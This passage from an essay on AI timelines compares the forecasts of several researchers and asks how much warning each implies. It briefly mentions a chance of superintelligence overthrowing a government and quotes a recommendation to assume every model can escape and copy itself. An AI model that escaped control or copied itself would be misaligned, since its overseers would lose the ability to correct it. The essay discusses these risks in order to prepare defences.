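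Erdil's estimate has also changed. In April 2025, when Patel interviewed him under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", he was among the best-known sceptics of short timelines. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account of another discussion, he then expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and he and his colleague Matthew Barnett disagreed mainly about how to interpret AI's uneven abilities. Erdil thought that acting independently over long periods might be much harder than the specialised skills AI had already mastered. The dates refer to slightly different events, but his median now appears to be more than ten years earlier.

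Some researchers expect even less time than Patel does. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the most gradual view, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society over decades, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan explained why in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025). An agent that books travel, for example, has to learn from failures in real organisations, but the data arrive slowly and few customers want to use an agent that is still learning. Where errors have serious consequences, people will wait until the agent is reliable. As AI takes over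 some parts of a job, the job shifts towards the parts it can't do. Narayanan therefore expects large changes but no sudden moment when AI becomes superhuman at running companies.

Even so, Narayanan doesn't rely on AI's incompetence for safety. He told Cotra that we should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself. He would like weak models to cause small problems early, so that defences can grow along with the threat. This is close to titotal's hope for warning shots, except that Narayanan wants people to produce the warnings by measuring and testing. If none came, he thinks the most likely reason would be that nobody had been measuring the right things.

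The forecasts differ in how much warning they imply. If Narayanan is right, errors will disappear publicly, one line of work at a time, and each improvement will give some notice of the next. Erdil's median leaves about 14 years to learn from failures, although a one-in-five chance of an explosion before 2029 is far too high to plan around that figure alone. If Patel or Kokotajlo is right, ordinary users' experience will be a poor source of warning. A model could still be miscounting mugs while automating research inside the company that built it, and most of its weaknesses might then disappear within a year or so. Signs of this would appear in the company's own records well before users could see them.

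Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies' internal records showed AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He replied that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads covers part of that description. Although the figure comes from the company itself and covers only research, it rose from under 1% to over 26% in about six months.
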